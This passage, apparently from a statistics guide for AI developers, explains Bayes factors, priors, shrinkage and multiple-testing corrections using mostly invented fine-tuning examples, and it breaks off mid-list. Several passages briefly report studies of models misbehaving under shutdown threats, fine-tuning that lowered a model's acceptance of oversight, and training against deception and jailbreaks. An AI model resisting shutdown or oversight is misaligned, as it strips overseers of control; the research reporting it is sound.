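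The same analysis gives a 19% probability that the training makes retention worse and only a 5% probability that it helps, although the data point towards helping. This happens because the software cut the slab based on the promised effect at zero and used the small piece below zero as the hypothesis of harm. That piece lies so close to zero that it predicts almost the same data as no effect, and so fits the results almost as well. The hypothesis of benefit fits worse because it predicts an improvement of around the promised 15 points.

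With a more cautious slab, the same data would barely have changed the probability of no effect. The 4-point gain has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a slab of width 5 centred on zero gives a Bayes factor of 1.06, which moves the probability from 50% to 51%. The rise to 76% is therefore evidence about the promise. A developer would make the equivalent mistake by taking the slab from the most impressive published result for a training method, finding a smaller improvement, and reporting that the method probably doesn't work.

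Gronau and colleagues also reanalyse a real trial of the hormone progesterone for women with bleeding in early pregnancy. Live births were 74.7% with progesterone and 72.5% with a placebo (p = 0.08). With the software's default slab, which at these rates implies differences of roughly 19 points, the probability of no effect rises from 50% to 80%. But they conclude that the data neither support nor undermine the treatment. The data were only about twice as likely under no effect as under a benefit, and the evidence stayed weak when they varied the slab's centre and width. A developer should at least recalculate across a range of slabs in this way before publishing a Bayes factor.

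### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

A statistically significant result can make zero more probable than it was before. At a given p-value, the Bayes factor for zero grows without limit as the slab gets wider relative to the standard error. At a p-value of 0.05, it is 1.5 when the slab is 10 standard errors wide and 14.7 when the slab is 100 standard errors wide. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys had worked out the mathematics by the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley presented it as a paradox in 1957.

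A developer can get the same result without changing the slab by using a larger sample, which shrinks the standard error. The numbers in this table are invented. In each row, the slab has a width of 5 points, the spike has 50% of the prior probability, the models disagree on 18% of prompts, and the p-value for the checkpoint claim is 0.05.

| Prompts | Standard error (points) | Estimated effect (points) | Bayes factor for zero | Probability of zero |
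|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.34 | −2.6 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 7,200 | 0.5 | −0.98 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 720,000 | 0.05 | −0.098 | 14.7 | 94% |

In the last row, a frequentist rejects zero at the conventional threshold, while a Bayesian gives it a 94% probability. The estimate is two standard errors from zero, which would be unusual if the effect were exactly zero. But under the slab, a real effect would typically be several points, so an estimate of a tenth of a point would be even more unusual. Zero is therefore the better explanation if these are the only two options.

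The argument is sound if they are the only options. For a fine-tune they usually aren't, since an effect of a tenth of a point is plausible. The developer in the last row should trust the 94% less than the interval, which shows that any effect is smaller than about 0.2 points. It makes no practical difference whether the true effect is zero or tiny.

If the slab were completely flat, with every effect size equally likely, the Bayes factor in favour of zero effect would be infinite whatever the data. A prior meant to express no opinion would therefore always lead to the conclusion that training had no effect. Maurice Bartlett pointed out this dependence on the slab's width in the same year as Lindley's paper.

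### The most a p-value can count against zero

Since the slab's width matters so much, a sceptical reader may want to compare zero with the slab least favourable to it. If zero still looks plausible, the reader doesn't need to know which slab is right.

If the slab is a bell curve centred on zero and the estimate is more than one standard error from zero, the odds against zero are highest when the slab's width is √(*d*² − *s*²). In the invented recipe claim, that width is 3.2 points and the odds are 1.5 to 1. A developer who starts with a 50% spike and uses a slab of this shape therefore can't end with less than 41% on zero.

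A more general bound needs only the p-value. Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger showed in 2001 that for a broad class of reasonable alternatives, and for any p below about 0.37,

$$B_0 \geq -e\,p\,\ln p$$

At p = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.41, so the odds against an effect of exactly zero are at most about 2.5 to 1. People who treat 0.05 as strong evidence often imagine odds closer to 20 to 1.

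The most generous bound puts the entire slab on the observed value. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage used it in 1963 in an influential paper for psychologists. Nobody could honestly hold such a prior, because it requires seeing the result first, but it sets an absolute limit. The table compares the three bounds.

| Result | p-value | Best bell-curve slab | Sellke, Bayarri and Berger | Slab placed on the estimate |
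|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented recipe claim | 0.096 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Any result at the usual threshold | 0.05 | 2.1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| Invented checkpoint claim | 0.003 | 18 to 1 | 23 to 1 | 89 to 1 |

All the odds are against an effect of exactly zero. If the prior probability of zero is 50%, the middle bound gives a posterior probability of at least 29% at p = 0.05. If the prior is 90%, the posterior is at least 79%, so a sceptic with good reason for that prior can dismiss any single result at the usual threshold. For the checkpoint's p-value, the posterior is at least 4% with the 50% prior and at least 28% with the 90% prior.

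A slab that allows only improvement can exceed the middle bound when the p-value is two-sided. For the recipe, the improvement-only slab in the earlier table gave evidence of 2.5 to 1 against zero, above the bound of 1.6 to 1. The bounds limit only the evidence against zero. A wide enough slab can make the evidence for zero arbitrarily strong.

In a study of Czech classrooms, p-values and Bayes factors led to different conclusions about modest effects but the same conclusions about large ones. Cartier van Dissel, Lintner and colleagues (2026), in *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?*, asked whether students favour friends of their own social background more strongly when their class contains more students from other backgrounds. For both better-off and poorer students, the estimated relationship was positive and significant at the 0.05 level. Their spike-and-slab analysis still gave "no relationship"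 a probability of 39% for the better-off students and 50% for the poorer ones. For friendships between boys and girls, where the estimates were four to five standard errors from zero, the same analysis gave no relationship a probability of about 1% or less.

### The dispute over the spike

Jeffreys thought that science needs something like a spike at zero. A researcher who only estimates effects will find that every estimate differs slightly from zero, and will keep mistaking noise for effects and adding them to the theory. Gronau and colleagues quote him as saying that "variation must be taken as random until there is positive evidence to the contrary". On this view, researchers should ask how large an effect is only after a test has shown that it exists.

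Edwards, Lindman and Savage used this to argue that significance tests, as ordinarily used, reject null hypotheses far too readily. In 1987, James Berger and Thomas Sellke showed that the problem doesn't depend on an odd choice of slab. If zero has a prior probability of 50% and the result is p = 0.05, zero keeps a probability of at least 29% under every slab that is symmetrical around zero and falls away on both sides. Casella and Berger's finding that one-sided p-values can agree with Bayesian probabilities shows that most of the conflict comes from the spike at zero.

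Critics reply that the prior shouldn't include a lump of probability at exactly zero. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin, and later the psychologist Geoff Cumming, argued for estimating effects instead of testing whether they exist. Gelman's position rests partly on the view, described earlier, that effects in the human sciences are practically never exactly zero. If so, a 50% lump puts half the prior probability on a hypothesis known to be false, and there is no point in calculating the probability that it is true.

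A developer can check how much the word "exactly" matters by replacing the spike at zero with a narrow bell curve of, say, half a point, which represents effects too small to notice. For the invented recipe claim, the Bayes factor moves from 0.75 to 0.78. For the checkpoint, it moves from 0.06 to 0.10, which raises the probability of the null from 6% to 9% if the null has a 50% prior. So with about 1,000 prompts, a spike at zero is a fair approximation of a negligible effect. Mulder likewise allows the prior probability of zero to represent the probability that an effect is practically negligible. The developer still has to defend the belief that negligible effects are as common as the spike implies, which Roger Berger disputed when he objected to giving them half the prior.

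The critics also complain that the slab's width matters a great deal and that a single study gives little help in choosing it. Navarro shares this complaint, which is harder to answer, and defenders of Bayes factors concede much of it. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, recommend Bayes factors for testing hypotheses but warn that priors affect them more than they affect estimates, even when there is plenty of data.

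For the invented recipe claim, widening the slab from 5 to 20 moves the best estimate, if the effect isn't zero, from a fall of 3.2 points to a fall of 3.9, which most people would treat as the same answer. But it also moves the Bayes factor from 0.75 to 2.14, which changes the hypothesis it favours.

Noise in the data also makes Bayes factors noisy, and Schad and colleagues stress that they can vary considerably between repetitions of the same experiment. Suppose the invented recipe truly lowers the failure rate by 2 points. Estimates from a single run would mostly fall between −6.7 and +2.7 points. With a slab of width 5, an estimate of −6.7 gives odds of about 10 to 1 against zero, while an estimate of 0 gives 2.3 to 1 in its favour, so two developers who followed the same procedure could publish opposite conclusions.

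### When exactly zero deserves a spike

Mulder gives three reasons for putting prior probability on zero effect. First, many effects that researchers test for may not exist, and Mulder cites an estimate that over 90% of the null hypotheses tested in psychology are true. Second, a model without an unnecessary effect is simpler. Third, an analyst who tests a hypothesis presumably finds it plausible. The third reason is weak for training interventions, because a developer may test "no effect" only out of habit or because a reviewer expects it. The psychology estimate doesn't carry over to fine-tuning either, and the particular experiment provides better reasons for putting prior probability on zero.

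**Inert data.** If a bug removes the corrective replies, as in the earlier example, the recipe's average effect compared with the control is exactly zero. A developer who has found such bugs before can estimate how often they happen and use that rate as the prior probability of the spike. It will usually be a few per cent, far below 50%.

A failed pipeline, such as an adapter that never loads, also produces a true zero, but here the spike needs its own standard error. With the 100 or so disagreements expected from such a failure, the standard error would be 1.0 point instead of 1.34, putting the 4-point fall four standard errors from zero. With a slab of width 5, the Bayes factor for zero drops from 0.06 to about 0.002. That should convince even someone who suspected a failed pipeline from the start that the effect is not zero.

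Cartier van Dissel and colleagues put a spike at zero because, under one of the three theories they compared, the mix of students in a class changes the opportunities for friendship but has no effect on preferences. Few theories of fine-tuning make such a definite prediction. Harmless fine-tuning has shifted unrelated behaviour often enough to make exactly zero a doubtful prediction, even for how much training on spreadsheet formulas changes flattery.

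A developer who has tried many similar interventions and found nothing has some reason to put a large spike at zero. But counting every non-significant result as no effect makes the spike too large. Suppose 20 earlier recipes each lowered the failure rate by 2 points, and the developer tested each with one run and a standard error of 2.41 points. Each test would have 13% power, so only two or three of the 20 would be expected to reach significance. The developer might conclude that 85% or more of such recipes do nothing, even though all of them worked. Past results justify a large spike only if their intervals were narrow enough to show that the effects were negligible.

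A spike at zero is hardest to justify in the most common comparison, where a developer fine-tunes a model on examples chosen to change a behaviour, confirms that the new weights loaded, and measures that behaviour. Similar training has usually changed the failure rate at least slightly, so the uncertainty is about the direction and size of the change. A prior over effect sizes with no spike describes that uncertainty better. It also leads more directly to a decision about adopting the model, which a Bayes factor can't supply without a judgement of harms and benefits.

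Readers will still disagree about the spike, so a developer can report the spike at which zero and a change are equally probable, which readers can compare with their own. It equals 1/(1 + *B*₀). For the invented checkpoint claim, it is 94% with a slab of width 5 and 85% with a width of 20. For the recipe claim, it is 57% and 32%. Anyone who thinks that four in five such fine-tunes do nothing should accept that this checkpoint probably changed, but should still doubt that the recipe has any effect.

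## Using priors over the size of the effect

A developer who doubts that any fine-tune has an effect of exactly zero can drop the spike and keep only the slab. The prior is then a single smooth curve that peaks at zero and falls away on both sides, so small effects are more probable than large ones, but an effect of exactly zero gets no special weight. The developer estimates the size and direction of the effect instead of testing whether there is one.

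### How the prior shrinks an estimate

Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with width *t*, and the study gives an estimate *d* with standard error *s*. Before the data, the height of the curve at a possible true effect θ is proportional to exp(−θ²/2*t*²). If θ were the true effect, the probability of the estimate would be proportional to exp(−(*d* − θ)²/2*s*²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which means adding the exponents, and the result is another bell curve, with

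$$\text{centre} = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\times d \;+\; \frac{s^2}{t^2+s^2}\times 0 \qquad\qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{s\,t}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}$$

The centre of the posterior is the developer's new best estimate. It is a weighted average of the study's estimate and the centre of the prior, here zero, so it always lies between them; this pull towards zero is called shrinkage.

For the recipe claim in the invented example, *d* is −4 and *s* is 2.41. With a prior width of 5, the estimate gets 81% of the weight and zero gets 19%, so the best estimate shrinks from a fall of 4 points to a fall of 3.2, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The probability that the recipe lowers the failure rate is the share of the new curve below zero, about 93%, and the probability that it lowers the rate by more than 2 points is 72%. The middle 95% of the curve runs from −7.5 to +1.0, so someone who accepts the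 prior can say the true effect has a 95% chance of lying in that range.

For more complicated models, software can estimate these probabilities by counting how many of its simulated values are below zero. According to Bowyer and colleagues, a key benefit of the Bayesian approach is how easy it is to calculate the probability that one model outperforms another.

An estimate shrinks more when its standard error is large relative to the width of the prior. If the two are equal, the estimate is halved. If the standard error is three times the width, only a tenth of the estimate remains. The checkpoint claim has a standard error of 1.34 points, so its estimate shrinks only to 3.7. When the prior matches the real spread of effects, shrunken estimates are right on average even for the most impressive results, so they avoid the exaggeration that comes from reporting only significant results.

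### The same data with and without a spike

The smooth prior gives the recipe a 93% probability of lowering the failure rate. The developer's calculation in the last section was also correct, but it used a prior with a 90% spike at zero, so the same data and width gave an 87% probability that the recipe has no effect.

If the recipe has any effect, both developers think there is a 93% chance that it is an improvement, and both put the best estimate at 3.2 points. But the developer with the spike thinks there is only a 13% chance that it has any effect, made up of 12% for an improvement and 1% for a deterioration.

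The two priors differ in how much probability they give to negligible effects. Before the data, the smooth prior puts the probability of an effect within one point of zero at 16%, and the prior with the spike puts it at 92%. The data reduce these probabilities to 12% and 89%. In both cases the odds of a negligible effect fall by about a quarter, so nearly all of the difference between the results comes from the priors. The factor by which the odds changed is the Bayes factor for a negligible effect. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, establish a formal connection between Bayes factors and probabilities of this kind.

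Very precise measurements of similar recipes could settle this disagreement. Out of 50 such recipes, the smooth prior predicts that about 8 would have effects within one point of zero, and the prior with the spike predicts about 46. A developer who has these measurements should build the prior from them.

Gelman and colleagues argue that when an intervention affects some cases more than others, a null hypothesis of exactly zero effect holds no particular interest, because the average effect depends on which cases are in the sample. Their method for guessing effect sizes does include a share of cases that don't respond at all, which is easily confused with a spike at zero. In the invented example, that share would be the fraction of prompts that don't respond to the training, while a spike is the prior probability that the whole recipe does nothing. If half the prompts can't change and some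 of the others improve, the average effect is still an improvement.

### Where the width comes from

The best source is a record of earlier interventions, scored on the same measure. Their estimated effects vary partly because the true effects differ and partly because of noise, so the developer has to remove the noise:

$$t^2 = \text{variance of the earlier estimates} - \text{average squared standard error}$$

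Suppose 12 earlier recipes had effects centred on zero, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and each had a standard error of 2.41. The prior width is then about 2.5 points, not 3.5. With only 12 recipes, widths from about 0.6 to 5.4 points would also be consistent with the record. If the earlier recipes had lowered the failure rate by one point on average, the developer could centre the prior on a one-point reduction instead of on zero.

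Drug regulators already accept evidence of this kind. The US FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections. The analysis formally included data from an earlier, placebo-controlled trial of the same product, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022. The guidance also stresses that earlier evidence must be relevant. When companies used adult data in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs for children, reviewers accepted this because the disease works similarly in both groups, though it progresses differently. A developer should also ask whether effects measured on last year's base model are a good guide to effects on this year's.

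Published effects are a worse source for a prior, because journals and researchers favour significant results. Gelman and colleagues call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. They also warn against relying on small pilots. In their example, 94 of 100 treated patients survive, compared with 90 of 100 untreated ones, and the data are consistent with anything from a 4-percentage-point drop in survival to a 12-point rise.

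Expert forecasts can help set the prior's width when other evidence is lacking, but experts tend to be overconfident, and their 95% ranges contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. If colleagues are 95% sure that the effect will be within 8 points of zero, their forecast implies a width of about 4 points, and a wider prior would be sensible. Gelman and colleagues describe a doctor who planned a trial with 126 patients, enough to detect a 25-point rise in survival. He accepted that the drug might not work, but was confident that if it did, the effect would be large. That belief amounts to a spike with a slab centred far from zero. Gelman and colleagues point out that, for a 25-point rise, the drug would have to save 250 people who would otherwise have died for every 1,000 patients treated.

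Gelman and colleagues sort patients into those who will survive anyway, those who will die anyway and those the treatment can save. The same reasoning works for prompts. In the invented example, the base model passes 700 prompts, which leaves 300 that could improve. Suppose 200 of those resemble the training examples. An improvement of more than 10 points would mean fixing over half of the 200 without making any other prompt fail. A developer who thinks that very unlikely could choose a prior width of 5 points, which gives improvements of that size a probability of about 2%.

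The same reasoning shows that the width of the prior should also depend on the choice of prompts. In one hypothetical trial, a treatment raises survival by 65 percentage points among carefully selected patients but by only 20 in a broader group, because the broader group contains a smaller share of people it can save. A prior based on prompts chosen to provoke flattery would therefore be too wide for ordinary conversations.

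The right width for the prior also depends on the base model's failure rate. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied what leads 23 language models to take actions that people would disapprove of. It expresses effects as changes in odds, and a prior can use the same scale. On that scale, a width equal to about 5 percentage points when the base model fails 30% of the time is only about half a point when it fails 2% of the time. A developer who kept the 5-point width for a rare failure would give a lot of probability to failure rates below zero, which are impossible.

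Shrinkage deals with chance, but it can't correct a biased test. Järviniemi and colleagues describe researchers who threaten a model with shutdown and keep adjusting the scenario until it misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. Almost any change to the scenario would have produced some of that fall, because the researchers had stopped adjusting when misbehaviour was unusually frequent. Keeping only prompts that the base model had just failed would be an equivalent mistake. Some of those failures would be bad luck, so even an unchanged model would do better the next time. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and randomly chosen models.

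### Sceptical priors and sensitivity checks

A sceptical prior is narrow and centred on zero, so that only strong data can produce a confident claim of benefit. One way to set its width is to give only a 5% probability to an improvement at least as large as the developer hopes for. If the developer hopes for a fall of 4 points, the prior's standard deviation is 2.4 points. This is about the same as the recipe's standard error, so the prior halves the estimate to 2.0 points, and the probability of some improvement is 88%. An enthusiast might use the same width but centre the prior on 4 points, which gives a best estimate of 4 points and a 99% probability of improvement. If the sceptic and the enthusiast would make the same decision, they don't need to agree on a prior.

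A sceptical prior centred on zero shrinks estimates of harm as well as benefit. If the observed failure rate had risen by 4 points, the same prior would have reduced the estimated increase to 2 points. This makes it a poor choice for a safety test, where the burden of proof should be on the developer. A wide prior, or one centred on a deterioration, would be more suitable.

The simplest sensitivity check is to repeat the analysis with several widths. The table does this for the invented recipe claim, without a spike.

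| Prior width (points) | Best estimate (points) | Probability of improvement | Probability of more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 74% | 6% |
| 2 | −1.6 | 86% | 41% |
| 5 | −3.2 | 93% | 72% |
| 20 | −3.9 | 95% | 79% |
| Unlimited (flat) | −4.0 | 95% | 80% |

Widening the prior from 5 to 20 changes the results very little, but narrowing it has a much larger effect, particularly on the probability of a worthwhile improvement. A developer can say with fair confidence that the recipe probably helps, but the claim that it probably helps by more than 2 points relies on the prior.

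The last row assumes a flat prior, which is needed to convert an ordinary p-value directly into a probability of improvement. That probability is one minus the one-sided p-value of 0.048. But a flat prior treats a 25-point fall as being as plausible as a 2-point fall, which few people who have fine-tuned a model would believe.

The shape of the curve can matter as well as its width. With a bell curve of width 5, an observed fall of 20 points would shrink to 16, yet under that prior the probability of an effect larger than 16 points in either direction was only about 0.1%. Averaging the prior and the measurement is a bad response when they conflict this much. It is more likely that the prior is wrong or the measurement is faulty, and the developer should investigate before reporting any figure.

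### Harm, negligible change and benefit

The probability of improvement includes the probability of trivial falls, such as a hundredth of a point. It is more useful to report how much of the posterior lies below, inside and above a region of practical equivalence around zero. For the invented example, the table uses a region that extends one point either side of zero.

| Claim and prior | Harm (rise of over 1 point) | Negligible | Benefit (fall of over 1 point) |
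|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, width 2 | 4.3% | 29.7% | 66.0% |
| Recipe, width 5 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 85.0% |
| Recipe, width 5, 90% spike | 0.3% | 88.7% | 11.0% |
| Checkpoint, width 5 | under 0.1% | 1.7% | 98.3% |

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) urged machine-learning researchers to replace significance tests with this kind of report. They compared five classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) in pairs on 54 datasets, a total of 540 comparisons. They treated accuracy differences of less than one percentage point as negligible and drew a conclusion only when one of the three probabilities exceeded 95%.

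Of the 341 comparisons without a significant difference, they could declare 74 practically equivalent and left the other 267 undecided. Of the 199 with a significant difference, 142 were also practically different, 51 were undecided and 6 were practically equivalent. Their prior made the posterior numerically match the ordinary test, so the new conclusions came from the region of practical equivalence, not from prior knowledge about classifiers.

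The 95% threshold follows from a judgement about how much worse a wrong conclusion is than no conclusion. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a loss of 20 units for a wrong conclusion and 1 unit for no conclusion, which makes a conclusion worth drawing only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20. In the invented example, the recipe with a width of 5 has an 85% probability of benefit. Announcing a benefit has an expected loss of 0.15 × 20, or 3 units, which is more than 1, so the developer should say that the result is undecided. If the loss from a wrong announcement were only 5 units, the expected loss would be 0.75, and the developer should announce the benefit.

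Choosing the limits of the region also takes judgement. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) says that analysts set them from experience and that no limits are uniquely correct. Still, the one-point region has become something of a habit. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) applies a region of 0.01 and a 95% threshold to methods for detecting features inside language models and to methods for changing them, although it scores the two on different scales. Benavoli and colleagues themselves say that one point is reasonable for classification but may not suit other fields. A developer testing for sycophancy can do better by setting the limits at the smallest effect that matters.

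Another popular rule compares the region with an interval instead of reporting probabilities. *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*, by the psychologist John Kruschke, describes the rule using the 95% highest-density interval, which contains the values where the posterior curve is highest. If the whole interval is inside the region, the analyst accepts zero for practical purposes. If it is entirely outside, the analyst rejects zero. Otherwise, the analyst decides nothing.

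This rule can give different answers for the same data depending on the scale used. Etz, Chávez de la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, imagine a hamster that correctly judges whether cheese is safe in 32 of 47 trials. Its owners regard any success rate between 47% and 53% as guessing. On the probability scale, the interval runs from 54% to 80%, entirely above that range, so they reject guessing. On the odds scale, it runs from 1.02 to 3.61, equivalent to success rates of about 50% to 78%, which overlaps the range, so they can't decide.

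The interval moves because converting to odds stretches the upper end of the scale, which lowers the probability curve there. The share of probability inside the region stays the same on every scale. Developers who report some results in points and others as odds ratios should therefore use the probabilities of harm, negligible change and benefit. If they want an interval, they can cut off 2.5% at each end of the posterior, which Etz and colleagues recommend as a quick fix.

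### Deciding whether to adopt the recipe

A developer deciding whether to use the recipe doesn't need to be 95% sure that it works. If every failure avoided is worth the same, the developer should compare the expected improvement with the number of points that would justify the recipe's cost. With a spike, the expected improvement is the probability that there is an effect multiplied by its expected size. For a 90% spike, that is 0.13 × 3.2, or about 0.4 points.

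| Prior for the invented recipe | Expected improvement (points) | If it is free | If it costs 1 point | If it costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 5, no spike | 3.2 | adopt | adopt | adopt |
| Width 2, no spike | 1.6 | adopt | adopt | reject |
| Width 5, 50% spike | 1.9 | adopt | adopt | reject |
| Width 5, 90% spike | 0.4 | adopt | reject | reject |

Everyone would adopt a recipe that costs nothing and has no harmful side effects, even a developer who thinks it probably does nothing. This is because adding a spike at zero to the prior makes the expected improvement smaller but can't make it negative.

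If the expected gain must exceed 1 point to justify adopting the recipe, the decision depends on the prior, and the developer can calculate where it changes. With a prior width of 5 points, the recipe is worth adopting unless the spike at zero holds more than 75% of the prior probability. Without a spike, it is worth adopting unless the prior is narrower than about 1.4 points. Colleagues can then discuss whether three-quarters of such recipes do nothing, which is easier than arguing about whether the result is "real".

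Some developers will want to count a new failure more heavily than an avoided one. Doing so makes little difference here, because a deterioration is unlikely given the data. With a width of 5 and no spike, counting each extra failure five times lowers the expected improvement only from 3.2 points to 3.0.

Either developer could also put off the decision and collect more data. In the earlier break-even example, each point is worth $24,000. If the recipe also costs $24,000, knowing its true effect for certain would be worth about $7,500 to the developer with the 90% spike, who might otherwise reject a good recipe. It would be worth about $4,000 to the developer with no spike, who might otherwise adopt a useless one. Another training run at $1,500 might be worth buying, but the $18,500 equivalence study planned earlier would cost more than it could save either developer on this decision.

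## Testing many behaviours, many interventions or the same model repeatedly

The calculations so far covered one behaviour, one intervention and one finished set of results. Developers often measure dozens of behaviours, try many versions of an intervention, and check the results while replies are still coming in. Each of these practices makes an impressive result more likely to appear by chance.

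### Many behaviours

Suppose fine-tuning changed none of 20 behaviours, and a developer tests each one independently at the 0.05 level. The chance of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%.

When tests share data, the chance of at least one false positive is usually lower than it would be for independent tests, but still too high to ignore. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. The six pairwise comparisons gave at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent tests. The rate was lower because each model appears in three of the comparisons.

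The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. With *m* tests, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and claim a change only for those before it.

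This keeps the chance of even one false claim at or below 5%, however the tests are related. False discovery rate control is less strict and allows, on average, up to 5% of the claimed changes to be false. The usual method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, compares the *k*th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then claims a change for that test and every test with a smaller p-value. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related.

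In the table, the sycophancy result from the invented example is one of 20, each for a different behaviour that the developer tested. The other p-values are also invented.

| Behaviour | p-value | Holm threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting ignorance | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Sycophancy | 0.0028 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| Inventing references | 0.0070 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
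| Refusing harmless requests | 0.0200 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| Revealing private data | 0.0400 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| The other 15 | above 0.05 | – | – |

Without correction, the developer would report five changes. Controlling the false discovery rate leaves three. Holm's correction leaves one, with sycophancy narrowly missing the threshold.

Holm's correction suits a public claim about a particular behaviour, where one false announcement would be damaging. For a first screening, the developer can control the false discovery rate instead, because it will retest everything on the list and can tolerate a few false leads. If the developer had named sycophancy beforehand as the one behaviour the training was meant to change, it could reasonably test sycophancy at an uncorrected 0.05 threshold and treat the other 19 behaviours as a screening for side effects.

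The correction has to cover every comparison the developer made, including those left out of the write-up. In the reanalysis of nine published models, Chandrahas highlighted the eight gaps between models with adjacent ranks but corrected for all 36 possible pairs, because a ranking implies a comparison of every pair. Mandujano Reyes tested six real models on 1,497 questions and found that 5 of the 15 gaps were significant before correction and 3 afterwards. In a second, equally defensible analysis, one of those three was not significant, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

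A stricter threshold also makes real harm easier to miss, so these corrections are a poor fit for safety checks. A developer who wants to claim that none of 20 behaviours got worse can run a non-inferiority test on each without correction, because the claim requires all 20 to pass. However, this requirement reduces power. If a harmless model has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it will pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. Even a 99% chance on each test gives only an 82% chance overall.

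Bayesian analysis does not automatically correct for multiple tests. A developer who gives each of the 20 behaviours its own 50% spike at zero implicitly assumes, before testing, about a one in a million chance that training left all 20 unchanged. Mulder points out that a fixed spike like this does not control for multiple testing, and recommends treating the size of the spike as unknown and learning it from all the results together. If every size from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before testing, the prior chance that all 20 are unchanged becomes 1 in 21.

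This can change the conclusion about a single behaviour. If the developer somehow knew that the other 19 behaviours had not changed at all, the spike for sycophancy would rise from 50% to 95%, and the probability that the checkpoint's sycophancy had not changed would rise from 6% to 54%.

### Estimating all the effects together

A hierarchical model applies the same idea to the sizes of effects. It treats, for example, 20 effects as draws from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution's centre and spread from the data. It then shrinks each effect's estimate towards the centre, and shrinks noisier estimates more.

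Suppose the 20 estimated effects average −1 point and have a standard deviation of 2.5, and each has a standard error of 2. Noise accounts for a variance of 4 out of 6.25, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Each estimate keeps 36% of its distance from the average:

$$\text{new estimate} = -1 + 0.36 \times (\text{old estimate} + 1)$$

The most impressive result, a fall of 6 points, shrinks to 2.8 points. The developer doesn't need a separate correction to keep the luckiest of 20 results from being overstated.

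*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI evaluations in this way. It is designed for nested data, where replies belong to prompts, prompts to tasks and tasks to broader areas of ability. Estimates for a task with few prompts can then draw on data from similar tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with simpler methods and found that ignoring the nesting could create spurious differences between AI models. A clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related items, accounted for the nesting, but its estimates varied more when the available data changed. For the effect of reasoning, the hierarchical models were four times less sensitive to such changes.

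Borrowing information across behaviours only makes sense if they are alike in the relevant way. Suppose one behaviour in the invented set of 20 got worse by 4 points, which is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.046). The hierarchical model shrinks the estimated decline to 0.8 points and gives a 75% probability that the behaviour got worse. That is probably a good correction if the behaviour is the tone of apologies, but 19 improvements in politeness and accuracy may be weak evidence about helping with dangerous requests. A developer can give dangerous behaviours their own group or analyse them separately, but should decide this before seeing which ones got worse.

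### Picking the best of many interventions

Suppose a developer tries ten interventions on one behaviour, and none of them has any effect. If the estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 points, the best of the ten will look about 3 points better than the comparison model on average. It has a 22% chance of looking like a statistically significant improvement. With 150 ineffective interventions, the best would look more than 5 points better on average.

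The remedy is to test the winning intervention again on fresh prompts and report only the new result. A useless intervention that won by 3 points would then show no improvement on average. Averaging the old and new results would leave about half of the false improvement.

Retesting the winning model on fresh prompts corrects for luck in the original prompts and replies, but not for luck in the training run. A claim about the training recipe therefore also requires retraining with new seeds.

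Kaplan picked two of the seven behaviours in the preliminary run and retested them on new questions. The estimated effect of harmful advice on self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12, and the effect on acceptance of oversight shrank from a borderline 16 points to about 3. The preliminary run had only about 25 prompts per behaviour, and its interval for self-interest implies a standard error of roughly 6 points. With that much noise, the largest apparent fall among seven unchanged behaviours would average about 8 points. Selection could therefore easily explain why both estimates shrank, though the effect on self-interest was large enough to show up again in the retest.

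Selection becomes a much bigger problem when software searches for methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. This produced about 150 scored methods per problem.

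The study guarded against selection by separating three kinds of test:

- **Search.** The agents saw their scores on the main benchmarks and tried to raise them, though they never saw the test questions.
- **Choice.** From the leading methods, the researchers picked the one that scored best on a further benchmark that the agents did not know about.
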